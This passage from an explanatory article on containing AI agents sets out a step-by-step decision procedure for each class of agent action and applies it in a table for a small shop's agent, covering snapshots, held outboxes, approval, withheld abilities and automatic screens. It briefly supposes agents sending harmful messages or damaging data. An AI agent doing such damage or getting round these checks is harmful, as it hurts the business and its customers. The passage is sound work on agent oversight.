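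Anthropic's order therefore seems right for most agents, but it doesn't mean that all the effort should go into the boundary. Even after the shop's email tool uses templates, adding the screen saves $4,150 a month, because some harmful messages fit the template.

Operators also have a practical reason to put their own effort into containment. Grossklags and colleagues treat protection as something a whole network shares and self-insurance as something each member has to buy alone. Screens for agents are somewhat like shared protection, since a vendor can improve a classifier for all its customers at once, but nobody else will back up the shop's orders.

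### A decision for each class of action

For each class of action on the list, the operator can go through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. **Does the job need this ability?** If not, withhold it. Withhold it too if the worst outcome is one that the business or the people affected could not survive.
2. **Can someone restore everything the action changes?** The copy must be out of the agent's reach and last long enough for someone to notice the damage. If a restore drill has confirmed this, allow the action with snapshots. An action open to compensation can also go ahead if the operator would accept that cost every time, up to a fixed total.
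3. **Can the agent keep working while its effects wait?** If so, hold them until a program or a person has checked them, using a system such as Cordon or Caper, or just an outbox.
4. **Is the action rare, and can the person approving it understand it?** If both are true, require approval.
5. **Would a narrower tool change any of these answers?** If so, build it and start again. If not, withhold the ability.

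An automatic screen can run alongside any of these decisions if it prevents more harm than its false blocks cause. Human approval comes late in the list because reviewers have limited attention. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. The experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice them in time.

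For the shop, the questions lead to these decisions:

| Class of action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the shop's code | Allow with snapshots | The owner has restored an old version in a drill |
| Correct the details of an order | Allow with snapshots | The old details are in a copy that the agent can't reach |
| Order up to $200 of stock a day | Allow, with a record of each order | The owner accepts the occasional cancellation fee |
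| Order more stock than that | Require approval | The agent needs the supplier's real answer, and large orders are rare |
| Cancel stale orders and tell the customers | Hold until checked | A program can look for paid orders before any email leaves |
| Answer a customer's unusual question | Hold until checked | The owner can read the draft while the agent does other work |
| Read the mail server's password | Withhold | The email tool logs in by itself |
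| Delete backups | Withhold | None of the agent's jobs requires it |

The owner has to revisit the table whenever a tool changes, and tools can change without notice. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, but the provider of a remote tool can change how it behaves after the company has approved it. If the supplier stopped accepting cancellations, for example, even a $200 stock order would need approval.
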